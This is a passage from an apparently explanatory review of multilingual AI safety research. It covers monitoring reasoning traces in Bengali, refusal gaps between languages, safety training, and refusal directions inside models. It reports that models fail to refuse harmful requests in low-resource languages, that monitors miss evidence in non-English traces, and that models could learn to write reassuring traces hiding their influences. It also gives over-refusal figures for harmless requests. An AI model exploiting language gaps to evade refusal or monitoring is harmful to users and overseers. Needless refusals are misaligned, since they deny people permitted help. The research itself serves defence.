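| Human translation into English | 63 (90%) | 5 |
| Machine translation into English | 56 (80%) | 9 |
| Bengali original | 42 (60%) | 2 |

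Thirty of the 100 traces did not contain the evidence. The monitor missed another seven when it read a good human translation into English, which is its ordinary error rate and unrelated to language. With machine translation, it caught seven fewer traces than with the human translation and raised four more false alarms. When it read the Bengali directly, it caught 21 fewer than with the human translation.

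The monitor also raises fewer false alarms in Bengali, so it may understand the text but flag too little of it. To test this, the researcher could adjust the Bengali threshold until the monitor raised five false alarms, as it does in English. If it then caught about 63 hints, the original threshold would explain the loss, but if it still caught only about 42, the problem would be comprehension.

Human translators may make a trace clearer without meaning to, which would exaggerate the cost of reading Bengali. Translating English traces into Bengali as well would help to correct for this. Let *L* be the true cost of reading Bengali and *T* the benefit of a translator's tidying, both in percentage points:

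Bengali originals compared with English translations: loss = *L* + *T*

English originals compared with Bengali translations: loss = *L* − *T*

If tidying helps equally in both directions, the average of the two losses is *L*. In the example, the first loss is 30 points. If the second were 20, reading Bengali would account for 25 points of the first loss and tidying for the other five.

The monitor should also quote the passage behind each verdict, since it can flag the right trace for the wrong reason. In *TRACE*, even the best guard's quotations scored only 14.9% on traces for overlap with the labelled evidence.

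The question and reply should stay in Bengali, so that only the language of the trace changes. A second round could keep the trace in English and translate the question and reply instead. This would measure how much worse a monitor does in the original ibuprofen example, where only the reasoning is in English.

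## How refusal varies by language and what multilingual training changes

Refusal should stop a harmful task before there is any misbehaviour for trace monitoring to catch. But according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, safety training rarely takes place outside English. Where it does, it covers only a handful of languages with plenty of text.

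### Comparing refusals fairly

The refusal gap for a language is a simple subtraction:

refusal gap = share of harmful requests refused in English − share refused in the other language

The result isolates the effect of language only if the requests mean the same thing in both languages and the judge applies the same standard to both sets of replies.

If translation softens a harmful request, the model has less reason to refuse it, which looks like a difference in refusal between languages. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translated seven English test sets into 11 languages, including Bengali, and recorded what went wrong. Translation models sometimes refuse to translate harmful requests, and a researcher who drops those items without reporting it may end up with a milder test than the English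 one. In two of the sets, 978 of 6,820 translations failed the first checks, and retries cut this to four. Later screening of the whole collection found that 1.2% of the items it covered were still in English, although they had passed the format checks. A second model rated 99.6% of the translations it assessed as keeping the original meaning, but the researchers don't treat this as a substitute for bilingual readers.

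The replies are also easy to misjudge. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI safety institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere. A model judged the replies of two open models in ten languages, then people checked its verdicts and overruled it where they disagreed. In Mandarin, Malay, Telugu and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, they avoided saying no directly. In Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, they sometimes wrote gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor help.

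Some researchers count every harmful request that the model doesn't refuse, while others count only replies that help with the harm. The first count can be much higher than the second, especially in a language the model barely understands.

A fair comparison also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Suppose three models each refuse 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones in English. Their results in Bengali, with invented numbers, might be:

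| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 0 points |
| B | 75% | 10% | 20 points |
| C | 75% | 1% | 20 points |

Model A has no refusal gap, but it would refuse many questions like the one about ibuprofen. Models B and C have the same gap for different reasons. Model C refuses fewer requests of every kind in Bengali but still distinguishes harmful from harmless ones about as well as in English, so making it refuse more often might be enough. Model B is worse at telling them apart in Bengali, and the same change would also make it refuse more harmless requests. Lucas (2026) likewise calls for evaluations that measure both resistance to attacks and false refusals in each language.

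### From the first studies to small open models in 2026

Researchers first measured how refusal varies by language in 2023 and 2024. Yong and colleagues (2023) found that a model could refuse a request in English but answer it in translation, especially in a low-resource language. Deng and colleagues (2024), who created the MultiJail set, found that low-resource languages led to unsafe replies about three times as often as high-resource ones. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) reports a similar tendency in GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 across the EU's 24 official languages.

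In the more recent *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) covered more languages and wrote a harmless counterpart for each of 385 harmful requests. They used Google Translate to put both into other languages, for 18 in all, and grouped the languages into four tiers by the amount of text available. English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French are in the top tier, and Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese are in the bottom one.

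When the researchers simply translated the requests, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of the harmful ones in the top tier of languages and over 70% in the bottom two tiers. It refused no harmful requests in Yoruba. In the bottom tier, the average failure rate was nearly 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 35% for Aya-Expanse-8B.

However, a language's tier only roughly predicts how often a model will refuse. Swahili and Hindi are both in the third tier, but Qwen failed to refuse 96% of requests in Swahili and Aya failed to refuse 95%, while Llama failed to refuse only 15% in Hindi.

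Ifebi and colleagues also sorted each combination of language and prompt version by whether the model mostly refused or mostly complied. Depending on the model, it mostly refused in 75% to 88% of combinations in the top two tiers and 31% to 50% in the third. They take this as a sign that refusal breaks down at a threshold. The bottom tier is less clear, because they class 95% of Aya's combinations there as mostly complying, which is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 35% on plain translations.

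These figures count missing refusals, whether or not the replies were harmful. The researchers excluded incoherent replies, but they checked only each reply's language, length and characters. If Llama misunderstood a Yoruba request and wrote fluently about something else, the reply would still count as a failure. A garbled machine translation could have the same effect. So Llama never refused in Yoruba, but it may have given fewer than 385 harmful answers.

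Models can also err in opposite directions. Al Sahili and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests outside English, while Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11 languages they tested. In Bengali, Llama would therefore be more likely to help someone it should refuse, and Qwen would be more likely to refuse the woman asking about her tablets. *Minionese* found that Qwen rarely refused harmful requests in Swahili, which was not among the 11 languages. The same model may therefore refuse too often in languages it handles fairly well and too rarely in one it handles poorly.

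### Larger open models

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (October 2026) tested larger and newer models in *How I Aligned Your Model*. To create matching requests, they replaced the words that made an English request harmful with blanks, translated the rest, and filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms. For example, a question about taking something through customs could be about heroin in one version and cheese in the other.

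They counted only answers that helped with the harm. For 200 requests from HarmBench, an English test set, and the versions they made in 60 languages, the results were:

| Model | Harmful answers, English originals | Harmful answers, translated versions | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
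| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |

The English results did not reliably predict the results in other languages. Olmo gave no harmful answers to the English originals but answered 13.7% of the translated versions harmfully, while Llama gave harmful answers more often in English. Gemma also gave more harmful answers in English on these requests, but on a second set of 500, its rate rose from 0.8% in English to 3.2% in translation. Whether a model gives more harmful answers in English or in translation can therefore depend on the requests as well as the model. Rewording may also explain part of each difference, since the translated versions contain different harmful terms from the originals.

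GPT-OSS-20B gave almost no harmful answers, but it refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. The true share is probably lower, because safety experts who checked a sample in 11 languages agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels, compared with 91% of the harmful ones. Even so, Qwen3.5-27B gave just as few harmful answers and refused only 3.5% of the harmless requests, so a model doesn't have to refuse that often to avoid harmful answers.

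Translated tests can miss failures that depend on local context. Neuwinger and colleagues tested requests in two versions with the same wording, except that one used generic harmful terms and the other named local groups, institutions and events. The two versions drew harmful answers about equally often, but of the requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one version, only 40% to 45% did so in both.

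### Commercial models and government tests

Developers of the strongest closed models publish some multilingual results, but often not for each language. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. When developers used the model directly, without added instructions, it avoided helping with 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. On Anthropic's website, where standing instructions accompany each conversation, it avoided helping with 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones.

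These averages could hide a large gap in one language. If each language had the same number of requests, the 94.67% average could reflect a failure rate of 2% in six languages and about 25% in the seventh. Nothing in the card suggests this happened. Anthropic attributes most of the model's decline from its previous release to requests about illegal drugs.

*Section 8* of an online digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Claude model, describes minimal differences between the same seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests and refused 0.06% of harmless ones. But all seven languages have far more text available than Yoruba or Swahili, where the small open models failed most.

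Faruna (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four West African languages (Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala). Tech Policy Press' *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* describes a 2026 benchmark, apparently this one, in which refusal rates fell by more than half in some cases. The test used only 14 requests, so each one changes a language's rate by about seven percentage points. The results suggest that commercial models can also have large gaps in refusal between languages, but the test is too small to measure those gaps precisely.

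The government institutes found smaller differences. They gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 requests involving violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override the models' safeguards. Safety in the nine other languages stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results. Mandarin, Japanese and Swahili all lagged behind English, so the gap wasn't limited to languages with little training text. Vij and colleagues call the results indicative, since they come from two models and a single run in each language. Both models are also well behind current ones.

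### Preference training in 12 European languages

If a model's refusals weaken outside English, its developer can add training examples in other languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* uses RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, to test how much this helps. Each request comes with a refusal and a harmful answer, and the model should prefer the refusal.

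The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. Let *p* be the probability of a reply under the model in training and *p*₀ its probability under the starting model. Training lowers this quantity, where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1 and *β* controls how far the model may move from where it started:

loss = −log σ(*β* × [log(*p*(refusal) / *p*₀(refusal)) − log(*p*(harmful) / *p*₀(harmful))])

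At first the model is identical to the starting model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves the probability of the harmful answer, the bracket becomes 1.39. With *β* at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

The researchers started from versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B that no longer reliably refused. This let them observe how training in one set of languages restored refusals in others. They then tested each model on 1,400 new harmful requests per language. These are the shares it answered harmfully:

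| Training languages | Training pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

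The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The study calls Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian low-resource, though they have far more text than Yoruba.

Training the 70B model only in English reduced the share of Slovenian requests it answered harmfully from 73.3% to 19.8%, so much of the training carried over. However, the rate was still 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 0.05% in English. Training in all 12 languages reduced the Slovenian rate to 1.5% and the Slovak rate to 0.7%. The weak-links account would predict strong but incomplete transfer from English, although we can't tell from these rates whether the weakness is in recognising harm or in acting on it.

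The 12-language set also has 12 times as many examples as the English one, so some of its advantage may come from the amount of data rather than the choice of languages.

The researchers also trained the 8B model on the same number of examples in one language at a time. After training only in English, which worked best, the model gave harmful answers to an average of 2.5% of requests across the 12 languages, compared with 20.8% after training only in Latvian. English-only training also did better than training in all 12 languages, which left an average of 3.5%. The evidence for the paper's conclusion that English alone isn't enough therefore comes mainly from the larger model.

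English-only training also made the 8B model less likely to reply in the user's language. The share of replies that did so fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A Slovak speaker might therefore get a safe reply but be unable to read it. GPT-OSS-20B answered no more than 2% of the RefusEU requests harmfully, but it almost always gave the same short refusal in English, whatever the language of the request.

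The training hardly affected general knowledge. On Global MMLU, a multilingual exam, the 70B model's average score fell from 73.0% to 72.7% after training in all 12 languages, and the 8B model's fell from 52.4% to 52.0%. But the preferred reply in every training pair was a refusal, and exam scores don't measure whether a model has also learned to refuse questions it should answer, such as the one about ibuprofen.

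### Training with matched harmless requests

Neuwinger and colleagues started from 2,000 harmful English requests, created versions in 44 languages, and kept another 500 requests and all their versions for testing. They also included harmless requests in their training data, made with the same templates as their tests. The harmless examples matter because safety training can make models refuse more harmless requests. In earlier work, Kanepajs and colleagues mention a method of generating multilingual safety data that had this effect.

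The training had two stages. The models first imitated refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, mixed with general instructions. They then went through preference training on replies they had written themselves. The results for three models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions were:

| Model and stage | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | School mathematics |
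|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, before | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
| After imitation | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3% |
| After preference training | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B, before | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0% |
| After imitation | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6% |
| After preference training | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
| After imitation | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| After preference training | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5% |

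The first two columns are averages over the multilingual versions of HarmBench, which the researchers did not use in training. In all three models, imitation sharply reduced harmful answers but increased refusals of harmless requests. Preference training then reversed some or all of that increase. Olmo ended up much safer on harmful requests, but it refused about seven times as many harmless ones as before.

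Llama's final rate of 5.3% is almost as good as its starting rate, but its refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, an independent set of requests meant to be harmless but easy to mistake for harmful ones. Neuwinger and colleagues found that about 20% of these requests were harmful, so some of the extra refusals may be justified. The difference between the two tests is still a reason not to judge a model only on harmless requests that resemble its training data.

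The loss in mathematics is also much larger than RefusEU's loss in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that the imitation stage changed the models too aggressively and that their general instruction data may not have been good enough. The RefusEU models skipped that stage, but they were tested on exam knowledge and not school mathematics, so the true difference may be smaller.

The HarmBench versions cover 60 languages and the safety training data only 44, so at least 16 were new to this training. Neuwinger and colleagues report that safety improved nearly as much in the new languages as in the others. A developer may therefore not need safety examples in every language, although the models had probably seen at least some text in the new languages during their original training.

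One model judged almost all the replies. Two judges from another model family confirmed the direction of the main results on 5,000 replies, but the size of the gaps could still be distorted if a judge is more lenient in some languages.

### The language of the safety reasoning

The training sets discussed so far contain requests and replies. A reasoning model can also learn from examples that include a reasoning trace, in which the model works out why a request is harmful before refusing it. A developer who adapts such examples from English for Bengali users has to decide whether to translate the traces as well as the requests.

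Al Sahili (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, compared the two options in a small exploratory experiment, done in a five-week course project. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and its developer had trained it to reason in the user's language. Al Sahili trained it further using about 1,000 English examples of safety reasoning and translations of them, then tested it in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi on two sets of harmful requests. The average shares of safe replies were:

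| Further training | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English questions, English traces | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated questions, English traces | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated questions, translated traces | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Translating both the questions and the traces gave the best results, but most of the gain came from translating the questions. Translating the questions raised the share of safe replies by 14.5 points on StrongREJECT and 7.8 on JBB, and translating the traces as well added another 2.1 and 1.0. If the test used all 100 harmful requests in JBB in each language, the 1.0-point gain is five replies out of 500.

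The model trained on translated traces often did better in English too. Al Sahili suggests that seeing the same reasoning in several languages taught it a more general habit. A model trained only on English traces may also be poorly prepared for requests that it would reason about in Thai or Hindi. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either. It used one small model and an automatic judge. The results don't include harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from refusing more requests of every kind.

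The case for English traces is that many models reason better in English and a monitor validated on English can read the traces. In Barua and colleagues' tests, a model could understand a mathematics problem in Telugu but still get it wrong by reasoning in Telugu. The same could happen with a borderline request if judging it takes several steps. Kanepajs and colleagues note that telling a model to think in English may make it safer but may also make it less effective in language-specific contexts.

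Training a model to reason about safety only in English is risky if it will reason in other languages when people use it, and developers can't fully control which language it reasons in. The model could have to decide how to handle a Bengali request while reasoning in Bengali, having practised safety reasoning only in English.

Training on translated traces may also make monitoring less reliable. A model that imitates approved Bengali reasoning learns what acceptable reasoning looks like in Bengali, as well as when to refuse. This could teach it to write reassuring traces that leave out what influenced its answer. Korbak and colleagues have a similar concern about rewarding models for acceptable traces. English examples carry the same risk, but developers are better equipped to detect it in English.

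On present evidence, translating the questions is the safer choice, because it produced most of the gain and leaves the choice of trace language open. Translating the traces makes most sense for a model that will reason in the user's language anyway. A researcher could settle the matter by training the same model on equal numbers of examples with English, translated or mixed traces, then testing each version on harmful and harmless requests while it reasons in English and in the user's language. If the version trained on English traces still handled both kinds of request well when reasoning in Bengali, translating the traces would be unnecessary.

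## Why a model can recognise harm and still not refuse

Llama-3.1-8B refuses most harmful requests in English and very few in Yoruba, but its replies don't show why. It may misunderstand a Yoruba request, fail to recognise that the request is harmful, or recognise the harm and answer anyway. Researchers have examined models' internal states to tell these failures apart.

### A score for harm

Dividing the harmfulness direction by its own length gives a direction *v* of length 1. A request's harmfulness score is how far its state *h*(*x*) lies along *v*:

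*v* = (mean harmful − mean harmless) / |mean harmful − mean harmless|

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

Real states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a model's average states are:

| Requests | Average state | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| English, harmless | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| English, harmful | (5, 4) | 6.4 |
| Bengali, harmless | (−1, 1) | −0.2 |
| Bengali, harmful | (2, 2) | 2.8 |

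The English difference is (4, 3), which has a length of 5, so *v* is (0.8, 0.6). The average harmful English request scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. If the model refuses whatever scores above 4, it will refuse this request but answer its Bengali counterpart, which scores 2.8. The model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in Bengali, where the harmful ones score 3 points higher. A direction computed from the Bengali requests alone would also point nearly the same way as the English one, with a cosine of 0.95.

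A developer could repair this model by lowering the Bengali threshold to 1.3, halfway between the two Bengali averages. They could instead add 3.6 × *v* to the state of every Bengali request, which would raise the harmful average to 6.4. But this would also raise the harmless average to 3.4, so the model would start to refuse harmless requests that score a little above that average.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) applied this method to chat models and called the result the refusal direction. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it weakened their refusals, so it seems to help cause refusal. A single direction is a simplification, though, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Adding any of them still had a similar effect on behaviour.

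Models also represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues examined models' internal states at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the full prompt, after the chat format's markers, requests clustered by whether the model would refuse.

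The researchers then added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. When they pushed the state of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction, the model changed its answer from no to yes. Pushing the state along the refusal direction could make the model refuse, but the model generally still answered that the request was harmless.

Most of the multilingual experiments read the model's internal state at the end of the full prompt, where the signals for harm and refusal can mix. If the state there still differs between harmless requests and harmful ones that the model answers, the model has probably recognised the harm.

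### Similar directions across languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, compared refusal directions from 14 languages, using machine translations of the same requests. The directions were nearly parallel across the languages in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests, which the paper calls safety-aligned. Adding the English, German or Thai direction reduced compliance with harmful requests to almost zero in most languages. The effect was smaller in Yoruba, where the English direction cut Gemma-2-9B's compliance from 58% to 28%.

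Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to poor separation. In English, the states for harmful and harmless requests form distinct clusters. In other languages the clusters are closer together, and the harmful requests that the model answers lie between them. To measure this, the researchers used the silhouette score. For each state, let *a* be its average distance from the other states in its own cluster and *b* its average distance from those in the other cluster:

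silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A state with *a* = 3 and *b* = 4 scores 0.25. The average is close to 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 1.9% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 82.9% |

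The clusters are clearly best separated in English, but separation doesn't explain why the model refuses so little in Yoruba. The Yoruba clusters are better separated than the German ones, yet the model refuses almost everything in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba clusters score well because they are compact. Another possibility is that both clusters have low harmfulness scores, as in the Bengali example. The silhouette score compares the clusters only with each other, so it doesn't show whether both are below the level at which the model refuses.

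### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in that set with very few resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added three more and tested them on Qwen2.5-14B. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, Tajik to Persian, and Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken in Russia. Adding the English direction had these effects:

| Language | Silhouette | Compliance before | Compliance after |
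|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24% | 1% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92% | 43% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 88% | 41% |

In this model, languages with better separation generally had more refusals. English had a silhouette score of 0.356 and a compliance rate of 5%, while Yoruba had a silhouette score of 0.085 and a compliance rate of about 62%.

Ivanova concludes that the direction is only partly universal. It nearly eliminated compliance in Belarusian but only about halved it in Tajik and Bashkir, much as Wang and colleagues found for Yoruba. Still, compliance in Tajik and Bashkir fell by 47 to 49 percentage points, which is a large effect for a direction that contains no information from either language. The model may handle Belarusian better partly because it can draw on what it learned from Russian.

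Comparing directions at a single layer can make a shared signal look language-specific. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine of about −0.01. But the two aligned better at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction aligned best with the English one at around layers 20 to 25. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) also found that the layers where signals of harm and harmlessness peak vary between models and languages.

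These results come from one model and machine translations. Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, a check that is least reliable for Bashkir. If some harmful requests lost their meaning in translation, adding any direction would have less effect.

### Harm that registers but scores too low

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested more directly whether models register harm in languages where they fail to refuse. They extended Wang and colleagues' requests to 23 languages, ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource. The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests. The average refusal rates were:

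| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was a refusal. People who checked 600 replies in the low-resource languages agreed with it 92.5% of the time. Most of its errors were answers it counted as refusals, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat lower.

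The researchers computed one harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in every language. They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the scores separated harmful from harmless requests. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In most languages the AUC was above 0.85, and even the lowest values were far above 0.5. Several combinations of model and language had a high AUC but few refusals.

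However, harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource ones, so fewer of them reached the range where models usually refuse. This kind of shift doesn't change AUC, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves their order unchanged. Adding the direction to Qwen's states increased refusals in low-resource languages, but it took a larger addition for refusals to peak than in high-resource languages. This may be why the English direction only halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik.

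### Recalibrating with a few examples

If the scores are only too low, a developer can keep the direction and change the threshold. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language often improved the classification. With so few examples, adjusting the threshold generally worked better than computing a new direction. A random direction calibrated on the same examples did worse, so the gain didn't come from the threshold alone.

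They then built this into the model. A small classifier, based on ten directions from high-resource languages, uses the model's state to label each request harmful or harmless. If the request is labelled harmful, the system adds the harmfulness direction while the model writes its reply. If it is labelled harmless, the system subtracts the direction to avoid a needless refusal. The system does not change the model's parameters.

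A useful summary of the result is selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. A model that refuses everything has a selectivity of zero. Across the six low-resource languages, the averages in percentage points were:

| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 |
| Calibrated on high-resource languages only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 |
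| With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 |

With the target-language examples, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while the rate for harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Scores on a multilingual knowledge exam hardly changed. Llama became worse when calibrated only on high-resource languages, so a developer can't safely skip the target-language examples.

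The method also worked on requests that native speakers had written or edited in Indonesian and related regional languages. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 6% to 68% in Qwen, from 15% to 89% in Gemma and from 16% to 60% in Llama. But these figures cover only harmful requests, and adding the direction to every request raised refusals slightly more than adding it selectively. The results are good evidence that the direction produces refusals in these languages, but weaker evidence that the method adds it selectively.

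Models still answered some harmful requests, and the cause differed by model. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of these requests harmless, so better calibration could help. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% of them harmful, but the model still didn't refuse after the system added the direction. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two causes.

Qwen's results in Amharic are the most extreme. The classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests, but for 52% of all harmful requests, the classifier flagged the request and Qwen still didn't refuse. The judge had instructions to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so in some of these cases Qwen may have been unable to write Amharic well enough either to help or to refuse.

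### Harmless requests that look harmful

How well a direction separates harmful from harmless requests also depends on which harmless requests researchers choose. Aziz and colleagues used ordinary instructions, which differ from harmful requests in vocabulary, topic and often length. A direction could separate the two sets by these differences without representing harm. A harder test would include a woman's question about which painkillers are dangerous with her blood-pressure tablets, since someone planning to poison a relative might use many of the same words.

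Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, ran both kinds of test on Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. They trained a classifier on the models' internal states for English requests and applied it to nine other languages. The easy test set harmful requests against unrelated instructions. The hard one used XSTest, a set that pairs unsafe requests with safe ones in similar wording. For Qwen, the AUCs included:

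| Language | Unrelated harmless requests | Similar harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Aya gave similar results. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages. In their view, Aziz and colleagues' recalibration may work by using a weak signal, so its success doesn't show that the signal is intact.

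Poor translation could produce the same pattern. To check, the researchers translated the requests back into English and measured how closely the spelling matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. This is reasonable evidence that poor translation isn't the whole explanation. However, one mistranslated word can turn a question about killing a computer process into one about killing a person while barely changing the spelling score.

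Part of the decline may also come from how models split words into tokens. Qwen needs about 8 tokens in Telugu for each English word, compared with about 1 in Mandarin. When Balani and Panda accounted for this, the effect of resource level was no longer statistically significant. Hindi doesn't fit the explanation well, since it needs about 5 tokens per English word but lost little accuracy. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of token splitting from that of resource level.

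Balani and Panda also used different layers for the two tests, choosing whichever worked best in English. For Qwen, this was layer 13 of 28 on the easy test and layer 23 on the hard one. If later layers are more specific to a language, a classifier trained on English at those layers would transfer less well to other languages, regardless of which harmless requests the test used. Balani and Panda also describe XSTest inconsistently, at one point calling the harmful half safe, so other researchers should check the labels before relying on the exact figures.

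### Why the measures disagree

Ifebi and colleagues measured silhouette and AUC on three models, using harmless requests with the same structure as the harmful ones. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the silhouette was lower than in better-resourced languages, but the AUC stayed at 0.85 or above. They conclude that the models register harm in these languages but too weakly to trigger refusal. In the lowest tier, both measures were worse. The AUC for Yoruba and Zulu approached 0.5 in late layers, and the silhouette for Guaraní was around zero or below.

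Two differences between the studies may explain why this seems to contradict Balani and Panda's result for Swahili. First, Ifebi and colleagues trained a new classifier in each language, while Balani and Panda applied one trained in English. A model could represent harm in Swahili along a somewhat different direction, which a Swahili classifier would find and an English one would partly miss. Second, Ifebi and colleagues made their harmless requests by replacing the phrases that made requests harmful, so a classifier could still tell the two kinds apart by those phrases. XSTest makes that harder because its safe requests contain similar phrases.

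Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, report much worse transfer to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English direction each language retained:

retained share = (*d*(en) · *d*(language)) / (*d*(en) · *d*(en))

In the two-dimensional example, the Bengali difference is (3, 1) and the English one is (4, 3), so the retained share is 15/25, or 60%. The researchers reported a retained share below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. In six of the 12, the share was negative, which means harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones on average.

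Cultural details don't explain the loss. Native speakers wrote a localised version of each translated request, and the literal and localised versions gave nearly the same direction, with cosines of 0.95 or more. For Swahili in Llama, the localised requests retained 28% of the English direction, almost the same share as the literal ones.

The choice of measure can't explain why these results differ from those of Aziz and colleagues, because harmful and harmless requests with the same average score should usually give an AUC of about 0.5. For Qwen2.5, the two teams read neighbouring layers, 16 and 15, so the requests are a more likely cause than the layer. Aziz and colleagues mostly used direct commands to do something harmful, while Oppong and colleagues used questions that a model should decline to answer. One team also derived its direction from English alone, while the other pooled ten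 languages.

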